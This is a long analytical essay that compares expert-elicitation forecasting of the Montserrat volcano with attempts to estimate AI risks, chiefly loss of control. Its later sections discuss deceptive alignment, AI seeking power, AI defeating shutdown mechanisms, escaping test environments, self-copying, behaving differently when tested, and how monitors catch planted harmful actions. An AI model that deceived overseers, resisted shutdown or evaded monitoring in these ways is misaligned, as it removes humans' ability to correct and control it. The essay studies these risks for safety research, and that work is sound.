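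The strength of this result depends on the baseline. The 2015 chapter, which draws on a longer review that the two published in 2014, does not give its value. If "uninformed" means 50 percent, the experts had positive skill whenever they gave the actual outcome more than 50 percent. Somebody who knew nothing about volcanoes except that disasters are rare could have given every life-critical scenario 5 percent and beaten that baseline each time the disaster did not happen. If the baseline was instead the past frequency of such events on Montserrat, beating it 62 times out of 75 would be strong evidence of skill.

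The number of positive scores also does not show how bad the others were. Suppose the baseline gives each of ten dangers a 10 percent chance, and one of them happens. A forecaster who gives all ten a 1 percent chance beats the baseline on nine, a success rate of 90 percent. But this forecaster's average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the baseline's 0.090, because the event that happened was given only a 1 percent chance. A committee that understated every danger could therefore do very well on the count. The most important failures for an evacuation decision are events that the experts considered unlikely but that happened. Aspinall and Wadge do not report how many of the 13 or so failures were of this kind.

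The 110 forecasts also provide less evidence than 110 independent tests would. The SAC usually met every six months and forecast the next twelve, so most half-years fell within two successive forecasts, and one quiet year could make a whole list of small probabilities look accurate. A single large collapse could determine the outcome of several scenarios. An assessment also expired at the next significant event. If a collapse came in the third month, an analyst had to decide whether to score the other forecasts over three months or twelve, and the shorter period would leave less time for the other events to occur.

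Aspinall and Wadge were scoring forecasts that they had helped to make. Someone had to decide which scenarios were life-critical and whether a borderline event had happened. The committee typically considered 10 to 30 scenarios at a meeting, so it probably produced more than 110 probabilities over the years. There is no sign that they chose the forecasts to flatter the committee. But the assessments are public, so an outsider could score all of them against several baselines and publish the average skill as well as the count. Until someone does, the test is fair evidence that the forecasts were better than ignorance, but weak evidence that they were better than estimates based only on how often such events had happened before.

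### How long the eruption would last

The question of how long the eruption would last can be followed from the early elicitations to the present. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) reports a March 1997 elicitation with five scientists in Britain and ten observatory staff. Their mean estimate was 2.4 years, apparently counted from then, which would have put the end in mid-1999. The upper end of the range was about 50 years. The scientists warned that there was "no rational basis" for predicting how long the eruption would last, and that readers should treat the method as experimental.

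The scientists who met in Antigua in December 1997 had a worldwide record of 167 dome eruptions, which lasted five years on average. They expected the eruption to last at least several more months, and more likely a few more years, but thought it unlikely to last more than another 15 to 20 years. According to the summary that Baxter and colleagues reproduce, the scientists thought activity would most likely continue at about the level seen so far, perhaps with modest increases.

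The largest collapse up to then came on 26 December, about three weeks after the meeting, and the volcano stopped producing lava the following March. A new dome appeared in November 1999, and the last of five phases of dome growth ended in February 2010, a little over 12 years after the forecast.

Whether the forecast was good depends on what counts as the end of an eruption. If the eruption ended in March 1998, it barely lasted the "several months" the scientists gave as a minimum. If all five phases are one eruption, as volcanologists usually treat them, it lasted about four times as long as "a few years" suggests but stayed within the upper limit.

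A simple calculation indicates how surprising 12 more years should have been. Suppose dome eruptions last five years on average and are equally likely to end in any year, however long they have already gone on. The chance that one continues for at least another t years is then:

e^(−t/5)

The formula gives 9 percent for 12 years, 5 percent for 15 and 2 percent for 20. The real record has a longer tail, so the true chances were probably higher. The outcome was therefore towards the long end of what the scientists could have expected, and their limit of 15 to 20 years was reasonable. Nobody can give the forecast a Brier score, because "unlikely" and "a few years" are not probabilities.

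The scientists were less successful at working out how to recognise the end of the eruption. In December 1997 they thought it could take up to a year after visible activity stopped to be sure it was over. The first pause lasted 20 months, so anyone relying on a quiet year would have declared the eruption finished in March 1999, eight months before the new dome appeared.

The SAC later adopted stricter criteria for the end of the eruption, set out in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* (Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues, 2017). The criteria required at least a year with no low-frequency earthquakes of the kind that moving magma causes, average sulphur dioxide output too small to measure (below 50 tonnes a day), and no ground movement that could reflect pressure building up at depth. The ground was still swelling in 2026, more than 16 years after the dome stopped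 growing, so the volcano appears not to have met the last condition. By that standard the eruption has also outlasted the 20-year limit.

### Whether it would start again

By October 2013 the pause had lasted twice as long as any before it, and islanders wanted to use the closed land again. Ten experts, who were observatory staff or members of the SAC, supplied the probabilities for a Bayesian network of causes and signs. The experts estimate how likely each sign would be under each possible cause, and the network uses Bayes' rule to work back from the observed signs to the cause. For an eruption within a given period, the rule is:

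odds of eruption given the signs = odds before the signs × (chance of the signs if it will erupt ÷ chance of the signs if it will not)

The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen.

The experts first considered which of two long-term patterns the volcano was following. In a "persistent" regime, a volcano spends about as long erupting as resting. In an "episodic" one, the rests are far longer than the eruptions, as they had been on Montserrat for centuries before 1995. The experts' pooled judgment was that the persistent regime was more than twice as likely as the episodic one, mainly because the volcano was still giving off gas.

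The experts then judged whether gas, earthquakes and ground movement meant that conditions in the shallow magma system were making an eruption more likely. The network weighted each sign by how sure the experts were about it, giving gas 41 percent, ground movement 38 percent and earthquakes 21 percent. The combined judgment was close to 50 percent, so the monitoring data changed the forecast only slightly, as the table shows.

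| When the next eruption would come | Before the monitoring data | After the monitoring data | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% | Did not happen |
| In 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% | Did not happen |
| In 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% | Open until 2043 |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% | Open |

The rule gives the fall from 38 to 32 percent if the observed signs were about three-quarters as likely before an eruption as otherwise. Three of the experts took the ground movement as evidence that an eruption was becoming more likely, while most of the others were unsure. In the discussion, some thought the swelling was levelling off and others thought it was still increasing.

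The organisers also asked the experts directly for the chance that nothing significant would happen in the next 12 months. The pooled answer was 67 percent, almost the same as the 68 percent that the network implied. Sheldrake and colleagues find this promising, but acknowledge that people might question whether the network was worth the added complexity. Since the same ten people supplied both figures, the match is evidence of their consistency rather than their accuracy. The network's advantage was that it showed where the experts were uncertain. They agreed fairly well on what a persistent volcano would do next, but agreed little about an episodic one. When asked how likely the observed gas and quiet would be at an episodic volcano, all but one gave a wide range centred on 50 percent.

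The forecast of a 32 percent chance of an eruption within a year did well, with a skill score of +0.59 against a baseline of 50 percent. Adding the first two periods together gives a 67 percent chance of an eruption within five years, which did badly, with a score of −0.80. One miss at 67 percent does not discredit the forecasters, because even good forecasters should be wrong on about a third of such forecasts.

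The long quiet since then is better evidence. If the chance of an eruption had been 32 percent in each of the 13 years since October 2013, the chance of no eruption would be less than 1 percent. At a constant 15.6 percent, the yearly chance of significant activity that the observatory's director gave in 2026, it would be 11 percent. The experts should have lowered their yearly estimate as the quiet years accumulated, and the 2026 figure suggests that they did. But a yearly chance of 32 percent was probably too high in 2013, perhaps because most of the experts' experience of this volcano came from a period when eruptions always resumed after a pause.

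### The signs on Guadeloupe in 1976

The weak effect of the monitoring data in 2013 is relevant to the Guadeloupe crisis, when scientists argued over the signs. Thea Hincks began a retrospective analysis of that crisis in her doctoral thesis, which *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* dates to 2007.

In November of that year, seven experts met in Bristol to estimate 62 probabilities for a Bayesian network of the crisis, and *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis of the 1976 Guadeloupe volcanic crisis* records their answers. Aspinall, who ran the session, pooled the answers twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on his view of each expert's experience. The highest weight was about 4.5 times the lowest, but the two sets of results were generally very close.

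A sign is useful if it is much more likely when its supposed cause is present than when that cause is absent. The table gives the pooled middle values for four of the signs.

| Sign | Possible cause | Chance of the sign without the cause | Chance with the cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide in the gas | Rising magma | 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| Fresh volcanic glass | Rising magma | 16% | 79% | 4.9 |
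| High tilt on borehole-type instruments | Deep swelling | 75% | 82% | 1.1 |
| High tilt by the "dry tilt" survey method | Deep swelling | 8% | 64% | 8 |

The experts put the chance that magma was rising, if there was already an intrusion at depth, at about 10 percent. Detecting sulphur dioxide would raise this only to 13 percent, and finding fresh glass to 35 percent. The borehole-type instruments gave the scientists almost no information, because the experts thought they would probably show high tilt whether or not the ground was swelling.

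On the experts' best estimates, earthquakes were a much more useful sign. They put the chance of a sustained swarm at 50 percent if magma was intruding at depth and under 0.1 percent if it was not, so a swarm would raise the probability of an intrusion from their initial 8 percent to 98 percent. But their ranges were very wide. The chance of a swarm could be as low as 4 percent with an intrusion and as high as 7 percent without one, in which case a swarm would slightly lower the probability of an intrusion, to about 5 percent. Combining the unfavourable ends of both ranges exaggerates the doubt, but the experts clearly did not know how strongly a swarm indicated an intrusion. Aspinall concluded that the diagnostic power of the signs was "generally weak" and would have been in 1976 too.

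The seven experts knew that the feared eruption had not come, so they may have given the signs less weight than they would have at the time. Still, if their estimates are roughly right, the evidence in 1976 could not support the confidence of either side. A fair summary of it would have been a wide range of probabilities, some high enough to justify an evacuation.

### No surprises and no deaths

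Aspinall and Wadge wrote in 2015 that no hazard had yet surprised the scientists, and that none had been larger or more intense than their scenarios allowed for. This record has some value, because a simulation cannot correct for a scenario that was left out. But the scenarios ranged from a decline in activity to explosions far larger than any the volcano had produced, so events were unlikely to fall outside them. The claim also does not show whether the scientists correctly judged when events would happen or how likely they were.

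Early assessments had given a significant explosion a 10 percent chance, and one happened on 17 September 1996. But the Montserrat Volcano Observatory acknowledged six months later that its scientists had not recognised the build-up while it was happening. Against a 50 percent baseline, a 10 percent forecast of an event that happens has a skill score of −2.24, even though one in ten events given that chance should happen if the forecasts are good.

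Galway's Wall, the southern wall of the crater, began to crack and crumble in October 1996, and the scientists considered whether it might fail suddenly and release a sideways blast. They judged slow crumbling the most likely outcome for the next three months, and that is what happened. By March 1997 they had significantly lowered their estimated probability of a catastrophic failure. But from November 1997 a new dome grew over the wall, and on 26 December the slope below it gave way. The dome then collapsed, probably with one or more blasts, and devastated the south-west of the island within about 15 minutes.

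The event was no surprise in the sense that the scientists had identified its type more than a year earlier, and had noted on 12 December that the dome was growing towards the south-west and sending flows down the valley there. However, the January 1998 risk assessment took its event probabilities from the hazard report of 18 December, which predated the largest event of the eruption up to then. Under the SAC's later rule, that report had expired before anyone used it to calculate the risk.

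The absence of deaths since June 1997 is also weak evidence about the forecasts. The authorities closed the dangerous land, so the forecasts of deaths among people living there were not tested. The relevant forecast assumed strict exclusion and gave a 0.35 to 0.5 percent chance of any death in six months. If that risk had held for the 17 years from mid-1997 to mid-2014, the chance of no deaths would have been 84 to 89 percent. If the true risk had been ten times higher, the chance would still have been 17 to 30 percent. The record can rule out only a constant risk above about 8 percent every six months.

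### Learning from what nearly happened

Disasters are too rare to test the forecasts, so an analyst can also ask how close the volcano came to one. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* argues for counterfactual analysis, which treats a past crisis as one of several ways events could have gone and estimates the probabilities of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volcano has had four great collapses, each with a 1 in 4 chance of heading towards a village. If all four missed, a simple count gives no disasters, but the counterfactual analysis gives one expected disaster and a 32 percent chance that the village would have escaped all four times.

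If the collapse of 26 December 1997 had happened on the northern side, it would probably have been much more destructive for the people still on the island. But a collapse to the north was unlikely that day, because the dome had been growing to the south-west for weeks. A large collapse would have been far more dangerous earlier in 1997, when the dome grew towards the north for several months.

The explosions of 1997 are harder to check against the forecasts. More than 80 occurred between July and October, and together they probably threw out over 25 million cubic metres of magma. A single explosion of that volume would have been at least as large as the one that the assessment called three times the reference. Some scientists worried at the time that the explosions might escalate. On 28 June, three days after the fatal collapse, Aspinall, then chief scientist, sent 12 of the 16 staff out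 of the observatory building, about 6.5 km from the volcano.

Whether a single explosion of that size was possible depends on where its magma would have come from. With a cross-section of 1,000 to 1,500 square metres and a length of about 5 km, the conduit held 5 to 7.5 million cubic metres. Even if the cross-section was twice the higher figure, the conduit held only 15 million. One explosion of 25 million would therefore have had to draw magma quickly from the chamber below, and many of the scientists doubted that such stiff, crystal-rich magma could do this. (Geologists have since found evidence of large explosive eruptions earlier in the volcano's history, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss.)

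Weather forecasters can estimate how a past storm might have developed by running a well-tested model many times with slightly different starting conditions. Volcanologists have no comparable model, so they must judge the probability of each alternative themselves. Counterfactual analysis can therefore alert them to a danger that the record of actual disasters leaves out, but it cannot independently check their probabilities, because both depend on the same experts' beliefs about the volcano.

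## How AI risks have been estimated so far

On Montserrat, the scientists combined an event tree, a simulation and probabilities from experts, whom they weighted by their results on test questions. Researchers who estimate AI risks have used event trees, simulations and expert probabilities, but apparently nobody has published an estimate of an AI risk that also weights the experts by their test results. Most of the numerical work is about misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and much less is about loss of control.

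### The proposal of December 2025

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, come closest to recommending the Montserrat procedure in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They divide risk modelling into scenario building, which sets out each step from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to the steps. They surveyed the field and found that researchers mostly did one without the other. Some built detailed scenarios without numbers. Others measured what AI systems can do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Benchmark results are an input to a risk estimate, but they do not give the chance that anyone will be harmed.

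Touzet and colleagues propose that analysts draw fault trees or event trees, ask experts for probabilities under a formal protocol, turn the answers into distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Analysts would link dependent steps with a Bayesian network and repeat the exercise as AI systems change. Developers would do this work, independent experts would audit it, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk that society had agreed to tolerate (Montserrat never had such an agreed level). They cite Cooke's 1991 book on elicitation when advising that experts be trained in judging probabilities and that the panel be varied, but they do not propose weighting the experts by test scores.

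They have not carried out the proposal for loss of control, but they do sketch a diagram for it, without probabilities. In the middle is "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". The causes on the left include deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Catastrophe is on the right, and barriers such as safety testing and international shutdown plans are in between.

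Earlier work they review is also incomplete. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew fault trees, without numbers, for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed broad bands of likelihood and severity because they thought precise probabilities were unsuitable for events with no history. Also in 2025, Luca Righetti used historical studies, elicitation and forecasting to estimate how much a given result in a laboratory test should raise the probability of bioterrorism.

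### Models of AI-assisted cyber attack

*Scalable Delphi*, a 2026 paper on using language models as panels of experts, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), lists AI-assisted cyber attack among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. The fullest example comes from the SaferAI group. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. For each they calculated:

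yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year, that 5 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly damage is $100 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20 percent, the damage more than doubles, to $207 million.

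The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step, as in the Montserrat tree. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

The team first estimated these numbers for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using records of past attacks and one expert reviewer for each scenario. They then used expert judgment to estimate how much AI would change the numbers, because nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes. Typically, they told the experts the hardest benchmark task that an AI system could solve, and asked how likely criminals with full access to that system would be to succeed at a given step. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of hacking competition puzzles and the other of real software flaws for which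 companies had paid rewards.

The human panel covered one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal files and demand payment. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists with a track record or experience of similar studies, and nine accepted. Each estimated up to 50 quantities, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered alone, discussed their answers online in sessions chaired by superforecasters, and then answered again. The process took weeks or months.

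The team did not use seed questions. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes giving experts simple calibration exercises, but these were training, and the simulation drew on every expert equally often. The study therefore has no evidence about whose ranges to trust. The team instead checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot measure accuracy, because the whole group might be far from the truth.

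The cyber simulation draws all its inputs from one expert at a time, whereas the Montserrat simulation drew each probability separately. This is an improvement because it keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the spread of the results reflects the disagreement on the panel.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Using nine human experts for all nine scenarios would have been too expensive, so the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer for eight of them. The model impersonated five imaginary security specialists from written descriptions, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

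Murray and colleagues could compare the human and language model panels on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on the language model's estimates, which gave a much lower total in this comparison. In other tests, the language model's estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and closely followed the trend of one of two groups of human experts. None of the tests compared either panel's estimates with actual damage.

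In the models, AI at the level of ability it had reached by October 2025 raised the risk in seven scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the shape of the ranges. The simulation calculates each mean with the formula from the Montserrat example, so a high upper limit raises the mean. Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest values without AI are 1, 2 and 9, which give a mean of 3. If the language model then gives 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 for attackers with AI, the most likely value rises by a tenth, but the mean falls by more than a quarter, to 2.2.

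Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and think the models are better suited to ranking dangers. They also think they may have underestimated the worst cases, because they asked for uncertainty about average damage, and people may not allow for the rare, enormous attacks that can contribute much of that average.

The team tested one of its reviewers by sending him twelve probabilities from a baseline model, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The Montserrat scientists could also have used this easy and sensible check. It shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but a reviewer who notices only 37 percent of such errors would still catch all three 5 percent of the time. The test also covered his knowledge of attacks without AI, for which records exist, while the difficult judgments were about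 the effect of AI.

A better test would compare forecasts with events. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal files once AI can solve every task in the second benchmark, a rise that security companies should be able to detect. Attributing it to AI would still be hard, since AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time. The team expects the method to work for loss of control but has not tried it there, and notes that this risk has no baseline without AI.

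### Carlsmith's estimate of 2021

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk of losing control of AI is now five years old. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six claims, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
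| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power with very costly results | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent. The estimate's main merit is that readers can see which step to dispute. But the probabilities are one person's, his accuracy was not measured with test questions, and small changes compound. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a tenth of its value would bring the original result to 8 percent. The estimate would now be of only historical interest, but later analysts have used its figures as data.

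### A simulation of loss of control to 2070

One of the later uses is in a preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been shown to have passed peer review. It is a bow-tie analysis, in which a diagram places the feared event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. The analysts chose six threats, estimated the chance that each would arise by 2070, and multiplied it by the chance that every barrier against it would fail. They then added up the six results. Their most likely values give the following:

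| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Wrong values become permanent | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
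| People misuse aligned AI | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |
| Total | | | 12.4% |

In the simulation, the median chance of loss of control was 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The analysts take this narrow range as a sign of robustness, although they quote a survey in which expert estimates ran from 10 to 80 percent.

The range is narrow because the simulation assumes that its inputs are unrelated. Like the Montserrat simulation, it draws its 23 threat and barrier probabilities separately, so their errors mostly cancel. But if AI systems turn out to be much harder to align than the analysts expect, most of the 23 will be too low together. Drawing every input from the same point in its own range, so that all are pessimistic or all optimistic at once, widens the 90 percent range to about 6 to 23 percent. With every input at its lowest value the total is 4 percent, and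 with every input at its highest it is 30 percent. The inputs are probably linked, but not perfectly. The analysts acknowledge that they did not model correlation. When they moved only the six threat probabilities to their limits, the result ranged from 8.2 to 17.9 percent, which extends well outside their 90 percent range.

The inputs have a weaker basis than the word "expert" suggests, because the analysts inferred them from published reports, surveys and web pages instead of convening a panel. They repeatedly note that they have no direct quotation for a range. They put the chance that AI escapes from a sealed test environment at 50 to 70 percent, partly based on role-playing games in which a person pretending to be an AI persuades another person to let it out. They support a 45 percent failure rate for alignment techniques with Carlsmith's 40 percent, but that was his probability that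 one kind of system is much harder to build than another, not an estimate of how often a technique fails.

The analysts also find it encouraging that their estimate of 12.8 percent agrees with expert surveys. But they took some of the inputs from the same surveys and authors, so a very different result would have been surprising. About a fifth of the total comes from people misusing AI that is still aligned, which many readers would not call loss of control.

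One of the preprint's main results is wrong by its own formula. The analysts give an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and conclude that safeguards would limit the damage in most cases. But their formula multiplies each consequence by the chance that control is lost, so the figure is low mainly because loss of control is unlikely in the model. Without that factor, the six consequences add up to about 14, which is off the scale because the formula sums outcomes that could happen together.

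The calculation is still useful because the analysts published all its inputs, so other people can check and change them. The errors described here would not be visible otherwise. But the 12.8 percent is best read as a summary of what several earlier authors believed, with a range that leaves out most of their disagreement.

### How well AI experts forecast

The Montserrat committee could score 110 of its own forecasts against what happened, but nobody can yet do this for AI risk estimates. The nearest evidence is how well AI specialists have predicted technical progress.

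In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. One was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists' forecasts implied a roughly 9 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and the superforecasters' forecasts implied roughly 2 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, though the specialists less so, with a Brier score of about 0.83 against 0.96. A single event cannot settle how good either group is, but this one suggests that knowledge of AI gave some advantage on this question and that both groups underestimated the speed of progress.

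A good record on such questions would not show that someone can judge how likely AI is to escape control. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. Participants doubted whether expert elicitation would transfer to AI at all, because few people know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, and because the procedure is expensive. The report also notes that groups of experts differ, so researchers lack a firm human standard for testing language models. ForecastBench, a running comparison of forecasts by people and AI systems, does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

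### Cooke's weights and AI

*Scalable Delphi* lists Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance, among the protocols that are standard in other high-stakes fields, but no published AI risk estimate appears to use it.

In the closest study, the experts are AI systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses Cooke's weights to combine several language models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the combined answers were right 85.85 percent of the time, compared with 86.52 percent for a rival scheme called global weighting. With fifty, Cooke's weights did better, at 87.42 percent compared with 86.78 percent.

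The differences are small, but they are consistent with the doubts about the Montserrat follow-up panel, which also had five seed questions. The study avoids the main difficulty with AI risk, because exam questions have known answers and the seeds came from the same subjects as the questions that followed. It doesn't show whether the weights would help with judgments that nobody can check.

### What developers and regulators ask for

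AI companies have mostly not tried to estimate probabilities of harm. Under their safety frameworks, a company applies stated safeguards if tests show that a system has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. The companies usually publish a verbal judgment about whether a system has crossed a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never measures the risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it. In civil aviation, by contrast, the American regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

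By late 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to work with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with the claim that the system is safe and gathers support for it, whereas an event tree starts with a hazard and traces how it could lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. Touzet and colleagues would use risk models as part of the evidence in a safety case.

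When a company puts numbers on a safety case, the probabilities of its claims multiply, as they do along a long path on an event tree. If the argument needs ten independent claims and the company is 99 percent sure of each, it can be only about 90 percent sure of the whole argument. For a system that could do catastrophic damage, a one-in-ten chance that the argument fails is not reassuring, even though a failed argument would not necessarily lead to disaster.

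The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further than the companies' own frameworks. It calls on developers who sign it to model systemic risks and names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they may do so in words or numbers. A developer can therefore comply by calling the risk of loss of control "moderate", even though nobody could later score that forecast for accuracy.

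## What carries over to estimating AI loss of control

A team that copied the Montserrat procedure for loss of control would first split the question into steps, perhaps three in a simple version. First, within a stated period, somebody runs an AI system with the abilities it would need to escape human control. Second, the safeguards around that system have a gap it could use. Third, the system uses the gap, and people cannot regain control. The team would use measurements and models for the steps they cover and ask experts about the rest.

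| On Montserrat | Closest counterpart for loss of control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Models of ash, wind and flows | Capability trends, test results, detection rates | No accepted theory of which goals training produces |
| About 1,500 volcanoes that might erupt | Small incidents with AI agents | No loss-of-control disaster to count |
| Seed questions about volcanoes | Short-term questions about AI tests and incidents | Skill on them may not carry over |
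| A new assessment every six months | A new assessment after each major release or incident | Abilities change a great deal between rounds |
| Monitoring by the observatory | Tests by developers and outside evaluators | A system may behave differently when tested |

### Measurements without a theory of goals

The volcanologists could not forecast the eruption from physics, but physics limited the possibilities they had to consider. Magma that left the chamber had to end up in the dome, the flows or the ash, so they could check any account of what was happening underground against the volume that had erupted. They had also learned the chamber's depth from laboratory tests of the rock.

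AI researchers also have measurements. They can track how well successive systems do on fixed tasks, record how often a system deceives its user in a staged situation, and plant harmful actions among ordinary ones to count how many a monitoring program catches. Suppose the program catches 95 percent, and a system makes ten harmful attempts, each caught or missed independently. The chance that at least one goes unnoticed is about 40 percent, and the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 10 trillion. The first figure matters if one unnoticed action would let the system escape, and the second if the developer would shut the system down after detecting one. Both figures depend on the assumption that real attempts would look like the planted ones.

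No known law connects an AI system's training to its goals. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers "grow" a system by fitting it to data instead of assembling it from parts they have designed, so they have no blueprint from which to predict what it will do in a new situation. They can measure how often it misbehaved in a test, but they cannot derive from its training which aims it would pursue if it had more freedom.

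The tests are not yet good enough to supply a probability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself to other computers. They called loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, but stressed that the phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so an analyst cannot put it on a branch of an event tree. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Only two studies examined self-copying, and their results pointed in opposite directions.

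The reviewers did not model how the eight properties would combine, which an event tree requires. Their evidence also comes from systems available up to mid-2025. They doubt that responsible researchers could ever run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. The Montserrat scientists did not face this limit, because they could observe the volcano's actual eruptions.

### No disaster to count

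The Montserrat scientists had a worldwide rate for very large eruptions and argued about which volcanoes to divide it among. Nobody has recorded a loss-of-control disaster, so there is no such rate for AI, and it isn't clear what would count as a trial.

Laplace's rule, which gave a 1 in 5 chance of an eruption in 1995, can produce a figure even when an event has never happened. If there have been n trials without the event, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is:

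m / (n + m + 1)

If a trial is a year and there have been ten, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 12, or 8 percent, for next year. If a trial is the release of an AI system, with 500 so far and 200 expected next year, the chance is 29 percent. If a trial is a single session with an AI system, and next year has as many sessions as all previous years combined, the chance is about 50 percent. These figures are so high partly because the rule starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which almost nobody would accept for this event.

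There is also a good reason to exclude the years without a loss of control from the estimate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a finding of broad agreement that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the abilities to escape control. If so, those systems could not have escaped, and their good record is about as informative as the quiet centuries of a volcano with no magma near the surface. Evidence from more capable systems would count for more, but there is much less of it.

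Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider whether the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people could serve as a reference class (a set of similar past events) for AI risk. They find that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every reference class relies partly on intuition, and that AI differs from other subjects in degree. Estimating the chance of a great eruption, which Montserrat had never seen, already took some intuition, and estimating the chance of losing control of AI takes much more.

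### Seed questions that resolve soon

The Montserrat test questions were a poor match for the judgments they were used to weight. A panel on AI could do better, because AI research produces new measurements every few weeks. The experts could give 5, 50 and 95 percent values for quantities such as these:

| Question | When the answer comes | Step it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| What share of an unpublished set of software tasks will the next leading system complete? | Weeks | Abilities |
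| What share of planted harmful actions will a named monitoring program catch? | Weeks | Safeguards |
| How many cases of agents exceeding their permissions will developers disclose in six months? | Six months | Safeguards |
| How much more often does a system misbehave when testers remove the signs that it is in a test? | When the testers publish | Use of the gap |
| How many minutes will operators need to stop every copy of a system in a drill? | The same day | Regaining control |

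The panel could also test whether skill carries over from one kind of question to another. The analyst would set the weights from the questions about abilities and score the pooled answers on the questions about behaviour. Ordinary cross-validation would not reveal a failure to carry over, because it splits the questions at random and so puts both kinds in each half. If weights from the ability questions did no better than equal weights on the behaviour questions, the analyst would have no case for using them on loss of control. Success would be weaker evidence, because a real loss of control differs more from any staged test than the two kinds of test differ from each other.

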